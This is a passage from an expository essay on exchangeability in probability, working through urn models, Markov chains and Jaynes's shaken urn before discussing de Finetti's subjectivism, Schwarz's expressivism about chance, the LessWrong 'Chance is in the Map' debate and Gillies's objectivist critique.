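Pemantle remarks that the exchangeability of these draws "appears to be a stroke of luck", and small changes to the rules can destroy it. Suppose a red ball goes back with one extra red, but a white ball goes back with two extra whites. Starting from one ball of each colour, red then white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and white then red has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The swap condition fails because the number of balls at the second draw depends on the first colour.

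*Some developments of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya sequences* (Chorbadzhiyska, Sariev and Savov, 2025) surveys recent work on which urns are exchangeable when a draw may add any mixture of any number of colours. For the draws to be exchangeable, every draw that changes the urn must add the same total number of balls. The draws are not exchangeable if the number of extra balls of the drawn colour is random. If the drawing continues for ever, no draw can remove balls either. Draws without replacement remove balls and are still exchangeable only because the drawing ends.

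Adding the same total each time is necessary but not sufficient. In an urn that Bernard Friedman studied in 1949, the drawn ball goes back with some extra balls of its own colour and some of the other. Suppose there are two of its own and one of the other, so that every draw adds three. Then

P(RRW) = 1/2 × 3/5 × 3/8 = 0.1125

P(RWR) = 1/2 × 2/5 × 4/8 = 0.1

The long-run proportion of red balls also shows that draws from Friedman's urn are not exchangeable. This proportion converges to 1/2 on every run, even if each draw adds a thousand balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. If the draws were exchangeable, θ would therefore be 1/2 with certainty, and the draws would be independent. But a red ball on the first draw raises the probability of red on the second from 1/2 to 3/5.

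The order of outcomes can also matter when the number of balls added changes over time. *Time-dependent Pólya urn* (2018) analyses urns in which this number depends on how many draws there have been. Suppose an urn starts with one white and one red ball, the first draw adds one ball of the drawn colour, and the second adds two. White, red, red then has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/5 = 1/10, while red, red, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 1/15.

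This failure is harder to notice because the swap condition still holds. On average, the added balls leave the proportion of red unchanged, so at any point all future draws have the same probability of red, namely the current proportion. The counts condition fails because the second draw adds twice as many balls as the first and so has more influence on the third. The next ball is red with probability 2/5 after red then white, but 3/5 after white then red. Sequences in which all future trials have the same probabilities given the past need not be exchangeable, but as Fortini and Petrone explain, they become so in the limit as the trials go on.

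Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1987) studied two-colour urns that gain one ball at each step, where the probability that the new ball is red can be any function of the current proportion of red. They proved that the colours form an exchangeable sequence in only three cases: Pólya's urn, an urn whose new balls are i.i.d., and an urn that always adds the colour of the first new ball. *Exchangeable Hoeffding decompositions over finite sets* (El-Dakkak, Peccati and Prünster, 2012) restates the theorem.

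So no urn of this kind can reproduce the tosses of the coin from the bag, whose bias is either 0.3 or 0.7, although those tosses are exchangeable. Three colours allow more possibilities. For example, black and green can count as one colour in a Pólya urn, with the toss of a fair coin determining which of the two to add.

### Known and unknown schedules

In Pólya's urn the probabilities change in response to results. They can also follow a schedule fixed in advance. Take two independent trials, the first with probability 0.9 of heads and the second with probability 0.1. Then

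P(HT) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

P(TH) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Order matters a great deal to someone who knows this schedule, even though neither trial affects the other and there is nothing to learn from the results. A single trial with a different probability is enough to make order matter. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sequence in which the first coin has one bias and every later coin has another.

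Now suppose the observer knows that one trial has probability 0.9 of a head and the other 0.1, but considers either order equally likely. Head-tail and tail-head then each have probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, so the trials are exchangeable. They are no longer independent for this observer. A head on the first trial makes it more likely that this was the trial with probability 0.9, so the probability of a head on the second falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Since trials in an infinite exchangeable sequence cannot be negatively correlated, this pair cannot be the start of one.

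The coins from the bag show how much depends on what the observer doesn't know. There are at least four ways to make two tosses with coins of bias 0.3 and 0.7:

| Method | P(HH) | P(HT) | P(TH) | P(TT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one coin at random and toss it twice | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Pick a coin at random afresh for each toss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Toss each coin once, in random order | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
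| Toss the 0.7 coin, then the 0.3 coin | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Only the last method makes order matter. Ramdas and colleagues warn against confusing choosing one coin for all the tosses with choosing a new coin for each toss. If one coin is used throughout, a long run will have either 30% or 70% heads, whereas choosing a new coin each time gives 50%. In the second case the bias changes from toss to toss, but the results have exactly the same probabilities as those of a fair coin, so no one could detect the changes from the results alone.

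For longer schedules, partial ignorance of the order may not be enough to make beliefs exchangeable. Suppose that de Finetti's marksman takes three shots, and his probabilities of hitting the target are either 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, because he improves with practice, or 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, because he tires. If both cases are equally likely, each shot alone has a 0.5 probability of hitting. But two hits followed by a miss have probability (0.02 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.17, while a hit, a miss and a hit have probability 0.08. The order matters because the second shot has the middle probability in both cases. If all six orders of the three probabilities were equally likely, every sequence with two hits would have probability 0.14. Averaging equally over every possible order produces exchangeable beliefs for any schedule.

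Trials with a known schedule still have a weaker symmetry, which *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* studies under the name weighted exchangeability. We assign a weight to each possible result of each trial, then divide the probability of each sequence by the product of its results' weights. The trials are weighted exchangeable if the quotients don't depend on the order of the results. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, a head on the first trial and a tail on the second each have weight 9, and the other results have weight 1. HT becomes 0.81 / (9 × 9) = 0.01, and TH stays at 0.01. HH and TT each become 0.09 / 9 = 0.01.

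Weighted exchangeability makes it possible to learn about something fixed from trials that differ in known ways. For example, a teacher who knows how hard each test question is can still estimate a pupil's ability from the answers. A counterpart of de Finetti's theorem holds for some lists of weights but not others. When it holds, every infinite weighted exchangeable sequence with those weights is a mixture of independent trials with the same weights. In 1988, Lauritzen worked out which lists satisfy the theorem when each trial has two possible results.

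### A chain that favours repeats

The same-side coin flipper showed that order can matter in a Markov chain even if every toss, taken alone, lands heads with probability 0.5. A stronger dependence makes this easier to see. Suppose the first toss is fair and each later toss repeats the result before it with probability 0.6. Then

P(HHT) = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

P(HTH) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08

In the chain, the probability of a sequence depends on how often the result switches, which happens once in HHT and twice in HTH. The difference in probability grows with length. Five heads followed by five tails are about 26 times as probable as ten alternating tosses that start with heads. Sequences are still equally probable if they start with the same result and have the same number of each kind of transition. This symmetry is weaker than full exchangeability and is called Markov exchangeability.

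Making the dependence weaker does not restore full exchangeability. Suppose a chain starts with heads with probability a, and that heads has probability s after a head and u after a tail. Exchangeability requires P(HHT) = P(HTH), which means

a × s × (1−s) = a × (1−s) × u

Unless a = 0 or s = 1, this gives s = u, so the last result has no influence on the next. Because P(HT) = P(TH), the first toss must then have the same probability of heads as the others, so the tosses are i.i.d. If a = 0 or s = 1, exchangeability requires the tosses to be either all the same or i.i.d. Ramdas and colleagues prove more generally that a chain in which the next result depends on any fixed number of earlier ones is exchangeable only if it is i.i.d. or constant.

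In a dependent exchangeable sequence, the probability of the next outcome therefore depends on all the earlier outcomes, not just the last one or the last ten, unless the sequence is constant. For the coin from the bag, the first toss is as informative as the latest one, even after a thousand tosses.

### Jaynes's badly shaken urn

Jaynes treats the badly shaken urn as a more general chain, in which the single-trial probabilities may change as well. A proportion p of the balls are red and the rest, q = 1 − p, are white. Each drawn ball goes back before the next draw. People usually treat such draws as independent, on the grounds that shaking randomises the urn. Jaynes accepts this as a practical approximation but calls it "deliberately throwing away relevant information".

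In his model, drawing a red ball raises the probability of red on the next draw by ε, and drawing a white ball lowers it by δ. Earlier draws have no further influence. The transition matrix gives the probabilities for the next draw:

| | After red | After white |
|---|---|---|
| Next is red | p + ε | p − δ |
| Next is white | q − ε | q + δ |

Let r_k be the probability of red on draw k for someone who has seen no results. Adding the two ways of getting red on the following draw gives

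r_(k+1) = r_k (p+ε) + (1−r_k)(p−δ) = (p−δ) + (ε+δ) r_k

This rule leaves one value unchanged, L = (p−δ)/(1−ε−δ), and each draw multiplies the distance from L by ε+δ. The first draw has r_1 = p, so

r_k = L + (p−L)(ε+δ)^(k−1) = [(p−δ) − (ε+δ)^(k−1) (pε−qδ)] / (1−ε−δ)

Jaynes obtains the second form from the eigenvalues of the matrix, which are 1 and ε+δ. If ε+δ is between −1 and 1, the last term goes to zero as k increases, and r_k approaches L.

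If p = 0.6 and ε = δ = 0.1, which is more clumping than a real urn would show, red has probability 0.7 after red and 0.5 after white. The probability of red is 0.6, 0.62, 0.624 and 0.6248 on the first four draws and approaches 0.625. Exchangeable draws would all have the same probability of red, so these draws are not exchangeable.

The influence of a known result also fades. If draw j was red, the probability of red on a later draw k is

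P(red on k | red on j) = L + (1−L)(ε+δ)^(k−j)

In the example this is 0.7 one draw later, 0.64 two draws later and 0.628 three draws later. So even when r_k has practically reached its limit, the draws are not exchangeable, because this probability still depends on how far apart they are. Taking only every tenth draw would multiply the influence by 0.2^10, or about one ten-millionth, and leave draws that are practically independent.

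Inference backward in time follows from the product rule:

P(red on j | red on k) = P(red on k | red on j) × r_j / r_k

If the first draw was red, the second is red with probability 0.7. If the second was red, the first was red with probability 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.62, or about 0.677. The two probabilities differ because red is more probable on the second draw (0.62) than on the first (0.6). They also approach different values as the draws get further apart. Knowing that either the first or the hundredth draw was red barely changes the probability that the other was, which is about 0.625 for the hundredth and 0.6 for the first.

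Jaynes complains that people often skip the backward calculation or, worse, run the forward formula in reverse. In this example, putting k − j = −1 into that formula gives 0.625 + 0.375/0.2 = 2.5, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1.

Forward and backward inference agree for every pair of draws only if r_k never changes, which requires pε = qδ. In that case L = p, and

P(red on k | red on j) = P(red on j | red on k) = p + q(ε/q)^|k−j|

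Jaynes gives a rough argument that a real urn might come close to satisfying this condition. Suppose the next ball comes from a top layer that contains the returned ball and four others, of which 60% are red on average. The probability of red is then (2.4 + 1)/5 = 0.68 after a red ball and 2.4/5 = 0.48 after a white ball. So ε = 0.08, δ = 0.12, and pε = qδ = 0.048. The chain in which each outcome repeats with probability 0.6 also satisfies the condition, with p = 0.5 and ε = δ = 0.1.

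Like the same-side flipper's tosses, the draws are still not exchangeable. With the top layer of five balls, the sequence red, red, white has probability 0.6 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.131, and the sequence red, white, red has probability 0.6 × 0.32 × 0.48 = 0.092.

### Which changes leave order irrelevant

| What changes | Can order be ignored? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn balls stay out of the urn | Yes, until it is empty | Reordering the colours only rearranges the numerators |
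| Each drawn ball goes back with one more of its colour (Pólya) | Yes | The total grows equally after either colour, and every draw adds the same weight of evidence |
| Draws add unequal totals for different colours | No | The first colour changes the total at the next draw, so the swap condition fails |
| Draws also add balls of the other colour (Friedman) | No | Dependence remains although the long-run proportion is certain |
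| Later draws add more balls than earlier ones | No | Later results count for more, so the counts condition fails |
| Someone picks the bias afresh for each toss | Yes | The results are i.i.d. |
| The probabilities follow a known schedule | No | Each result has its own probability at each position |
| The probabilities follow a schedule in an unknown order | Yes, if every order is equally likely | Averaging over all orders removes the effect of position |
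| The probabilities drift up or down, in an unknown direction | No, for three or more trials | The middle of the schedule stays in the middle |
| Each result affects only the next few (chains, Jaynes's urn) | No, unless the trials are i.i.d. or all the same | Recent results count for more than distant ones |

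## The subjectivist view: the unknown probability is a way of writing one's beliefs

De Finetti held that all probabilities are degrees of belief. This makes the phrase "unknown probability" puzzling. Someone who wonders how likely a bent coin is to land heads is not wondering what they or anyone else believes, and on this view it isn't clear what else they could be wondering about.

His theorem removes the puzzle, because anyone with exchangeable credences about an endless series of trials already reasons as if learning about a fixed θ. A subjectivist can therefore use θ and μ as shorthand for credences about heads and tails, without supposing that θ is a quantity in the world.

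Sometimes θ is a fact about a physical object. De Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, imagines 1,000,001 urns of a million balls each, one urn for every possible number of white balls from zero to a million. Someone picks an urn at random and draws from it, returning each ball. Here θ is the proportion of white balls in the chosen urn, which anyone allowed to look inside could check. Pólya's urn gives the results almost exactly the same probabilities, but nothing inside it corresponds to θ. If a hidden urn determined the probabilities, it would need to have from the start the composition that Pólya's urn approaches only after endless additions, and by then Pólya's urn would hold more balls than there are atoms in the world.

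De Finetti recalls old demographers who explained the mortality table by imagining that the Fates drew a white or black ball for each of us every year. He finds the hidden urn even more artificial. For Pólya's urn, he calls θ "mythical", meaning that it is useful in a calculation but absurd as a description of the urn.

The comparison shows that the formula works equally well with or without a hidden fact, so its success is not evidence for one. It doesn't show whether a bent coin has such a fact. The coin's shape stays the same from toss to toss, and many people would say that θ is a fact about that shape. *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction* (Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk, 2007) offers another Bayesian reading of unknown probabilities, which divides the context into possible "circumstances" and does not rely on infinite exchangeability.

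The theorem can seem pointless to a reader who never believed in objective chances. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)*, admits that the equation "seems to state the obvious" and wonders whether it matters only to people who aren't already devout Bayesians. De Finetti gives this view some support in the preface Wagenmakers is discussing, where he presents the theorem as a bridge from the older theories to his own. It lets a subjectivist obtain the results that frequentists wanted without having to say what it means for single events to be "equally probable" and "independent" in the frequentist sense.

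### What limits a subjectivist's credences

In *Probabilism*, the English version of an early essay, De Finetti (1989) considers a numerologist who believes that the number 7 has a probability of 9/10 of coming up in a lottery draw and the number 39 a probability of 8/10. The rules of probability require only that he give a probability of at least 7/10 to both numbers coming up, because the probabilities that each fails to come up add to 3/10. De Finetti agrees that the numerologist is crazy, but compares the fault to thinking castor oil the most delicious drink in the world. He holds that whatever probability someone gives to an event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong".

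The philosopher Alan Hájek complains that the subjectivist view permits states of belief "that we would normally call crazy". Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, quotes the complaint and replies that it confuses what probabilities are with how people should arrive at them. De Finetti thought that probabilities were always matters of judgement, but that the judgement should be rigorous and use all the available information. Berkovitz relies mainly on de Finetti's later writings, and in the 1974 paper de Finetti does ask people to take reasonable account of symmetries, frequencies and analogies. Still, a numerologist whose beliefs are coherent seems to make no mistake on this view except to ignore good advice.

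Exchangeability constrains the numerologist more. Someone who considers the draws of a lottery exchangeable, and who rules out no long-run frequency in advance, will stop expecting 7 after enough draws without it. Subjectivists rely on frequencies as much as anyone else does. In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) describes a thumbtack tossed onto a pavement. A person with no idea which way it tends to land may reasonably give "point up" a probability of 1/2. After seeing similar tacks land point up 6 times in 20, the same person may well change this to about 0.3. In a later chapter, Jeffrey calls the influence of statistics on belief "the truth in frequentism".

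### Deriving the rule for learning about chance

Schwarz argues that de Finetti's view explains something that its rivals have to assume. To learn about a chance from results, scientists multiply the weight of each θ by θ^h (1−θ)^t and rescale. Besides the ordinary rules of probability, this method assumes that the tosses are independent given θ, and that anyone who is sure the chance of heads is θ must have a credence of θ in heads. Philosophers call the second assumption the Principal Principle.

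Schwarz imagines God creating a world in which chance is a basic physical quantity. God turns a dial to set the chance of heads, then chooses how each toss will land. Any series of results is compatible with every setting except 0 and 1. Why, then, should equal numbers of heads and tails make anyone confident that the dial is near 1/2?

A believer in basic chances will answer that equal numbers would be very improbable if the dial were at 0.9. But "improbable" here means only that the results would have a low chance. The believer needs the Principal Principle to get from a low chance to a low credence, and that principle is what needs explaining.

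Defining chance as frequency doesn't help either. If the chance of heads in ten tosses is the proportion of heads among those ten, then the assumption that the tosses are independent given the chance is false, because they are like draws from an urn without replacement. Someone who knew that the chance was 0.5 and had already seen five heads would be certain that every remaining toss would land tails.

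For de Finetti, having credences about θ is just having the corresponding exchangeable credences about results. The theorem gives both the weights μ and the factor θ^h (1−θ)^t, and dividing one credence by another gives the learning rule. This view needs no principle connecting results to a separate fact about chance, because all the credences are about results.

This is a gain, but the subjectivist still has to assume exchangeability, just as the believer in chance has to assume a principle that links two kinds of fact. The rules of probability guarantee neither assumption. The advantage Schwarz sees is that exchangeability concerns only results, so it doesn't require information about one part of reality to shape opinions about a quite separate part.

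### From "chance does not exist" to true statements about chance

Schwarz quotes the mathematician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who conclude that "if we dispense with objective chance, nothing is lost", but he thinks this must be an exaggeration. Taken strictly, de Finetti's view implies that radium-227 has no half-life, although physicists put it at about 42 minutes. Schwarz wants to keep statements about half-lives. He models his account on expressivism, best known as the view in ethics that "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude to stealing and does not describe a fact. He suggests that statements about chance express symmetries in the speaker's credences about outcomes.

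He starts from what Skyrms calls a pragmatic reduction of chance. Skyrms identifies a person's credence in the statement "the chance of heads is 0.7" with the weight that μ gives to 0.7, without translating the statement into other words. Someone with exchangeable credences about an endless series of tosses thereby has credences about chance, even if they never think of the word.

Expressivists in ethics struggle to explain sentences that combine attitudes with ordinary facts, a difficulty known as the Frege–Geach problem. It arises here because μ covers only the values of θ, while people also have credences in mixed statements, such as "this coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, and at least one of the first three tosses will land heads". Schwarz multiplies the credence that the chance is 0.7 by the probability of the result given that chance. For the coin from the bag, this gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.3³),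 or about 0.49. Doing the same for every combination extends the person's credences about results to cover chances as well, and the original credences determine the whole extension.

Statements about chance can now be true or false, depending on a value of θ as well as the complete series of results. Someone who calls a coin biased towards heads conveys that they expect more heads than tails, and that a few tosses would hardly change that expectation.

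This view also allows people to be mistaken about chance. The extended credences don't tie the half-life of radium to anyone's opinion of it, so people can be wrong about it and may never find out. On this view, it is false that the chances would be different if our beliefs about them were different.

A remaining worry is that the subjectivist view may not let us say that someone's probabilities are wrong, only that we disagree with them. Suppose two scientists have seen the same data but their credences have very different symmetries. One writes in a textbook that the half-life of radium-227 is 42 minutes, and the other writes 42 years. Each can call the other mistaken, but we want to say that the second is wrong, not merely that we side with the first. Bayesians usually reply that different starting beliefs tend to converge as data accumulate, so only very strange ones would still favour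 42 years. Schwarz proposes, as an optional last step, declaring such starting beliefs irrational. One or more sets of initial credences would then be correct, and the chances that people ought to believe in would come from those.

This step gives up de Finetti's claim that coherent credences cannot be wrong, and it requires the correct credences to have the right symmetries. Schwarz himself doubts that ideally rational credences are exchangeable, so he appeals instead to the limits of memory. Fifty tosses have 2^50 possible sequences, about 1.1 quadrillion, and no brain could store a separate credence for each. But a beta distribution over θ requires only two numbers, and updating it after a toss means adding 1 to one of them. He conjectures that brains store credences in roughly this way, and that chances seem real to us because our internal models contain them.

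If Schwarz is right, people have exchangeable credences because such credences take little mental effort. That would explain the habit, but it would not show that the scientist who believes in 42 years has reasoned badly. It would also make the theorem less important, as Schwarz acknowledges, because credences about chance would be in the brain from the start and nobody would need to derive them from credences about results.

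### The debate over "Chance is in the Map"

Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) brought Skyrms's version to a wider audience with *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The map in the title stands for our beliefs and the territory for the world. They argue that a doctor who gives a treatment a 60% chance of success may be describing their own beliefs rather than a property of the drug. The doctor began with exchangeable beliefs about patients and has seen enough patients for μ to concentrate near 0.6. Similarly, researchers who call their data i.i.d. can mean that their own beliefs are symmetrical.

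Herrmann and colleagues claim that ordinary statistical reasoning doesn't need chances. They say they are not denying that chances exist, although they lean that way. But the paper's title goes further, and so does a line describing chances as "helpful coordinates on our mental map, not fundamental properties of reality".

A commenter called TAG objected that physical chances may exist even if an account of reasoning needs only beliefs, just as drawing something on a map does not remove it from the territory. TAG argued that there is plenty of evidence that people have degrees of belief, so the choice is between degrees of belief alone and degrees of belief together with chances. TAG added that physical chances are most likely to be found in quantum mechanics, which the essay mostly set aside.

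Another commenter, quiet_NaN, wrote that uncertainty about a face-down card or a chaotic but deterministic system comes from the observer's lack of knowledge, but that uncertainty about a quantum measurement is in the world itself, unless one adds something to the theory to remove it.

Herrmann conceded much of this. He replied that the theorem does not rule out chances, and that some versions of quantum mechanics, such as GRW, make chance fundamental, so anyone who gives those theories some credence should not dismiss chance altogether. But other versions are deterministic, including Bohmian mechanics and Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory. To recover the usual quantum probabilities in many-worlds, physicists and philosophers tend to add a principle about how a rational person should reason or choose. Herrmann thinks this makes the probabilities look more like part of our description of the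 world than part of the world itself. He maintained that for cards and chaotic systems, the theorem is strong evidence against treating chances as real things.

TAG has the stronger logical argument. Even for cards, the case against chance rests on the physical fact that the card's face is already settled. The theorem shows only that we can make the same inferences without chance. But quantum mechanics leaves Schwarz's question open. If GRW is true, the chances it describes are in the world, and we still have to explain why results should be evidence about them.

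A third commenter, cubefox, raised an older difficulty. People say things like "I thought the probability was low, but it was actually high". If probability is only degree of belief, this seems to mean "my degree of belief was low, but it was actually high", which is a contradiction. Schwarz's extension avoids the contradiction by separating a person's credence from the chance it is about. The essay's simpler version doesn't offer this solution.

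Whether a person's beliefs are exchangeable depends on what they know. One commenter noted that people normally have exchangeable beliefs about coin flips, but might not if they knew the initial conditions of each flip. Because of the same-side bias, for example, someone who sees which side faces up before every flip has reason to give different flips slightly different probabilities, while someone who doesn't can treat them all alike. This fits the subjectivist view, since two people watching the same coin can disagree about whether a single θ applies to it without either being mistaken.

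### Exchangeability and Hume's problem

Hume asked what reason we have to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Later writers tried to supply a general principle, such as John Stuart Mill's uniformity of nature, or compared nature to an urn, as the economist Stanley Jevons did. In Zabell's view, a judgement of exchangeability replaces both the principle and the comparison.

Given that judgement, learning from frequencies is a matter of consistency. Suppose someone has exchangeable credences and a μ that spreads smoothly over the whole range. If they see 700 heads in 1,000 tosses and still give the next toss a probability of 0.5, they contradict the credences they started with. Zabell calls this a "coherence explanation" of induction. It doesn't give a single correct probability for the next toss, because the answer depends on μ, but μ matters less as data accumulate.

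De Finetti took the idea from Henri Poincaré, who had explained in a similar way why dice and roulette wheels give nearly equal frequencies. The outcomes of a roulette wheel are almost equally probable whatever the distribution of speeds at which people spin it, within broad limits. In de Finetti's version, the starting beliefs take the place of the speeds.

Zabell considers this one of the few direct solutions to a deep problem in philosophy. He says critics would have to attack either the idea of probable belief or the way Hume posed his question. That seems too strong, because a sceptic can accept both and still decline to judge past and future exchangeable. For example, someone might treat tosses before midnight as coming from one coin of unknown bias and tosses after midnight as coming from another, with the two biases independent. These credences obey every rule of probability, yet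 no number of heads today would change this person's predictions for tomorrow. Exchangeability is also not enough by itself, since someone already certain of θ learns nothing from the tosses.

We must also choose how to describe the trials. Jeffrey, adapting a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, defines a "goy" as a girl born before the 22nd century or a boy born after it begins. About 49% of recorded births have been girls, and those same births have been goys. If we take probabilities directly from these statistics, the first child born in the 22nd century has a 49% probability of being a girl and a 49% probability of being a goy. But for that child, being a goy means being a boy, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

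Suppose we judge births exchangeable under both descriptions. An early birth and a late one are then equally likely to be girls, and also equally likely to be goys, so a late birth is as likely to be a boy as a girl, and every birth is a girl with probability 1/2. The same reasoning applied to pairs makes two girls as probable as a girl followed by a boy, so each has probability 1/4. In an endless series, θ must therefore be 1/2, and the births are like tosses of a coin known to be fair, so earlier births give no information about later ones. Anyone who wants to learn from birth records has to choose one description, and Jeffrey says this choice is a matter of judgement and not of statistics.

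So the theorem implies that a person who starts with an inductive attitude will keep it in their later beliefs, but it gives no reason to start with one. This would not have troubled de Finetti. *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought* quotes a passage showing that he thought Hume had formulated the question correctly. In *Probabilism* he asks why he expects an event to happen instead of why it will happen. He still sees practical value in the laws of nature, but as laws of thought that people use to make forecasts. He wrote in 1974 that he wanted the theorem to present induction as a natural way of reasoning about observable facts, without metaphysical entities.

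Jeffrey, in *Probabilism and Induction*, offers a solution with even fewer assumptions. Suppose someone tosses a possibly loaded die a hundred times and counts 21 aces, without noting which tosses gave them. This person's probabilities for an ace on each of the hundred tosses must add up to 21. If the hundred tosses and the next one all have the same probability of an ace, that probability is 0.21. The argument doesn't need θ, an infinite series, or even exchangeability. It only requires the 101 probabilities to be equal once the count is known.

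Laplace's rule gives a slightly different result: the next toss has a probability of 22/102, or about 0.216, rather than the same probability as each of the hundred tosses already counted.

Jeffrey anticipates the charge that he begs the question by assuming that the next toss has the same probability as the earlier ones, when the sceptic wanted to know why it should. He replies with the example of guessing a stranger's weight by weighing someone of similar build. Critics accept the reading of 132 pounds as information but dismiss the judgement of similarity as mere opinion. Jeffrey holds that reading a scale and judging builds are both acquired skills, and that the first is just more widespread. He denies that his view licenses people to believe whatever they like, because although anyone can say "132" or "212" at random, hardly anyone could believe it.

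This is a fair description of how people form opinions, but it will not persuade a sceptic, who can ask why the skill should keep working. People can also disagree about what the skill detects. Just as someone who judges two strangers to be of similar build is looking at their bodies, someone who judges a hundred tosses alike may be relying on facts about the die and how it is thrown.

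## The objectivist view: order can be ignored only if the trials are in fact independent

Objectivists think that exchangeable beliefs are safe only if the trials really are independent and have a constant chance of each outcome. On their view, anyone who ignores the order of the trials without reason to believe this is taking a risk.

Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, a chapter of his book *Philosophical Theories of Probability*, argues for this view at length. He finds subjective probability plausible for rain tomorrow, an election or a horse race. He doubts it for cases that look objective, such as a die that careful tests show to be perfectly balanced, or a uranium isotope whose probability of decaying within a year follows from figures in physics textbooks. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who developed the subjective theory independently of de Finetti, accepted a second,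 objective kind of probability for such cases. De Finetti did not, and used exchangeability to explain why these probabilities seem objective. Gillies replies with a game in which assuming exchangeability leads to very bad predictions.

### The game of red or blue

A fair coin toss sets a running total s to either 0 or −1. At each go someone tosses the coin again, adding 1 to s for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. The result is blue if the new total is 0 or more and red if it is negative. The rules are symmetric between the two colours, so each go, taken alone, is blue with probability 1/2.

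The tosses are independent, but the colours are not. Once s has reached 20, for example, the next twenty goes are certain to be blue. Oddly, the first three goes are still exchangeable. Each sequence of three that includes both colours has probability 1/16, and three blues and three reds each have probability 5/16. Order starts to matter at the fourth go:

P(blue, red, blue, red) = 1/32

P(blue, red, red, blue) = 0

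The second sequence is impossible because the total must be −1 at the first red and −2 at the second, and one toss can't take it from −2 to 0.

Someone who knows the rule can work out the total whenever the colour changes. It is 0 when the colour changes from red to blue and −1 when it changes from blue to red. The total can return to the same value only after an even number of tosses, so a run of one colour that starts with a change always has an odd length. If the current colour has come up j times since the last change, the probability that the next go changes it is 1/(j+1) when j is odd and zero when j is even. For example, in a blue run that has lasted three goes, the total went from 0 to 1 and then, with equal probability, to 0 or 2. The next go is red only if the total is back at 0 and the coin lands tails, so the probability of red is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

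Now compare two forecasters, Ms A and Mr B, who see only the colours. Ms A knows the rule. Mr B assumes that the colours are exchangeable and starts from a uniform μ, so he predicts by Laplace's rule of succession.

The decimals of π, 1415926535 and so on, can stand in for the coin, with odd digits as heads and even digits as tails. The first digit is odd, so s starts at 0. The second is 4, a tail, so the first go is red. The next 33 goes are all blue, as the total moves between 0 and 6, and the one after that is red. These 35 tosses include 17 heads and 18 tails but produce 33 blues and only 2 reds.

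| After go | Colours so far | Mr B's probability of blue next | Ms A's probability of blue next | Next colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 red, 1 blue | 0.50 | 0.50 | Blue |
| 3 | 1 red, 2 blue | 0.60 | 1 | Blue |
| 4 | 1 red, 3 blue | 0.67 | 0.75 | Blue |
| 10 | 1 red, 9 blue | 0.83 | 0.90 | Blue |
| 34 | 1 red, 33 blue | 0.94 | 0.97 | Red |
| 35 | 2 red, 33 blue | 0.92 | 0.50 | Blue |

Late in the blue run the two forecasters nearly agree, but their forecasts diverge when a red appears. Ms A immediately cuts the probability of blue to 0.5, because she knows that the total is now −1. Mr B barely changes his forecast, since a coin strongly biased towards blue would also produce an occasional red. The next digit was blue, and Mr B's forecast looked better than hers. If it had been a second red, Ms A would have been certain of a third, while Mr B would still have given blue a probability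 of 0.89. The reds could then have lasted as long as the blues had, and Mr B would have expected blue for nearly the whole run.

In the betting scheme that Gillies uses to measure belief, Mr B names a price for a bet, as a fraction of the stake, and Ms A chooses the stake and whether to buy or sell. After 99 blues followed by two reds, Mr B prices a bet that pays £100 on blue at about £97. Ms A can sell him the bet knowing that it won't pay out. His beliefs are still coherent, because she needs extra knowledge to see that he must lose.

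### Why long stretches mislead

Long stretches of one colour are normal in this game. About 8% of the runs that follow a change of colour last more than 99 goes, whereas a fair coin practically never lands heads a hundred times in a row. The colours don't even out in a longer game either. By the arcsine law, a standard result about running totals of this kind, the rarer colour has about an even chance of making up less than 15% of the goes, whether the game lasts a thousand goes or a billion.

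Mr B therefore usually sees a large imbalance, and the longer the record, the surer he becomes that the imbalance reflects a fixed θ. After 900 blues in 1,000 goes, he is about 95% sure that the long-run proportion of blue lies between 0.88 and 0.92. But with probability one, the proportion never converges, because it rises above 99% and falls below 1% infinitely many times. Anyone with exchangeable beliefs is certain that this will not happen.

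The evidence against Mr B is in the order of the colours, which he considers irrelevant. In long games, the proportion of blue has nearly the same distribution as it would for coins whose biases came from a beta distribution with a = b = 1/2, which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. Someone who saw only the final counts from many separate games could hardly tell the games from the coins.

### From the game to objective independence

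More data will never lead Mr B to suspect that order matters, because his beliefs about the remaining trials stay exchangeable whatever he sees.

Gillies concludes that we should assume exchangeability only if we have good reason to think that the trials are objectively independent. De Finetti meant exchangeability to replace the idea of independent trials with a constant chance. If Gillies is right, this reduction would be circular, because we would need that idea to decide when to assume exchangeability. *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 4* (2014), a blog summary, reports his broader conclusion that objective probabilities seem to exist and that relative frequencies have a role in studying them.

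De Finetti's own examples give the objectivist some support. His reasons for excluding the marksman's shots and rainy days look like facts about the processes, and an objectivist would cite the same facts to show that the trials are not independent. *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 9* (2014), another post on the same blog, reports Gillies' point that actions in an economy are often not independent either, because people react to what others do or are expected to do. Gillies favours an objective theory of probability only for the natural sciences.

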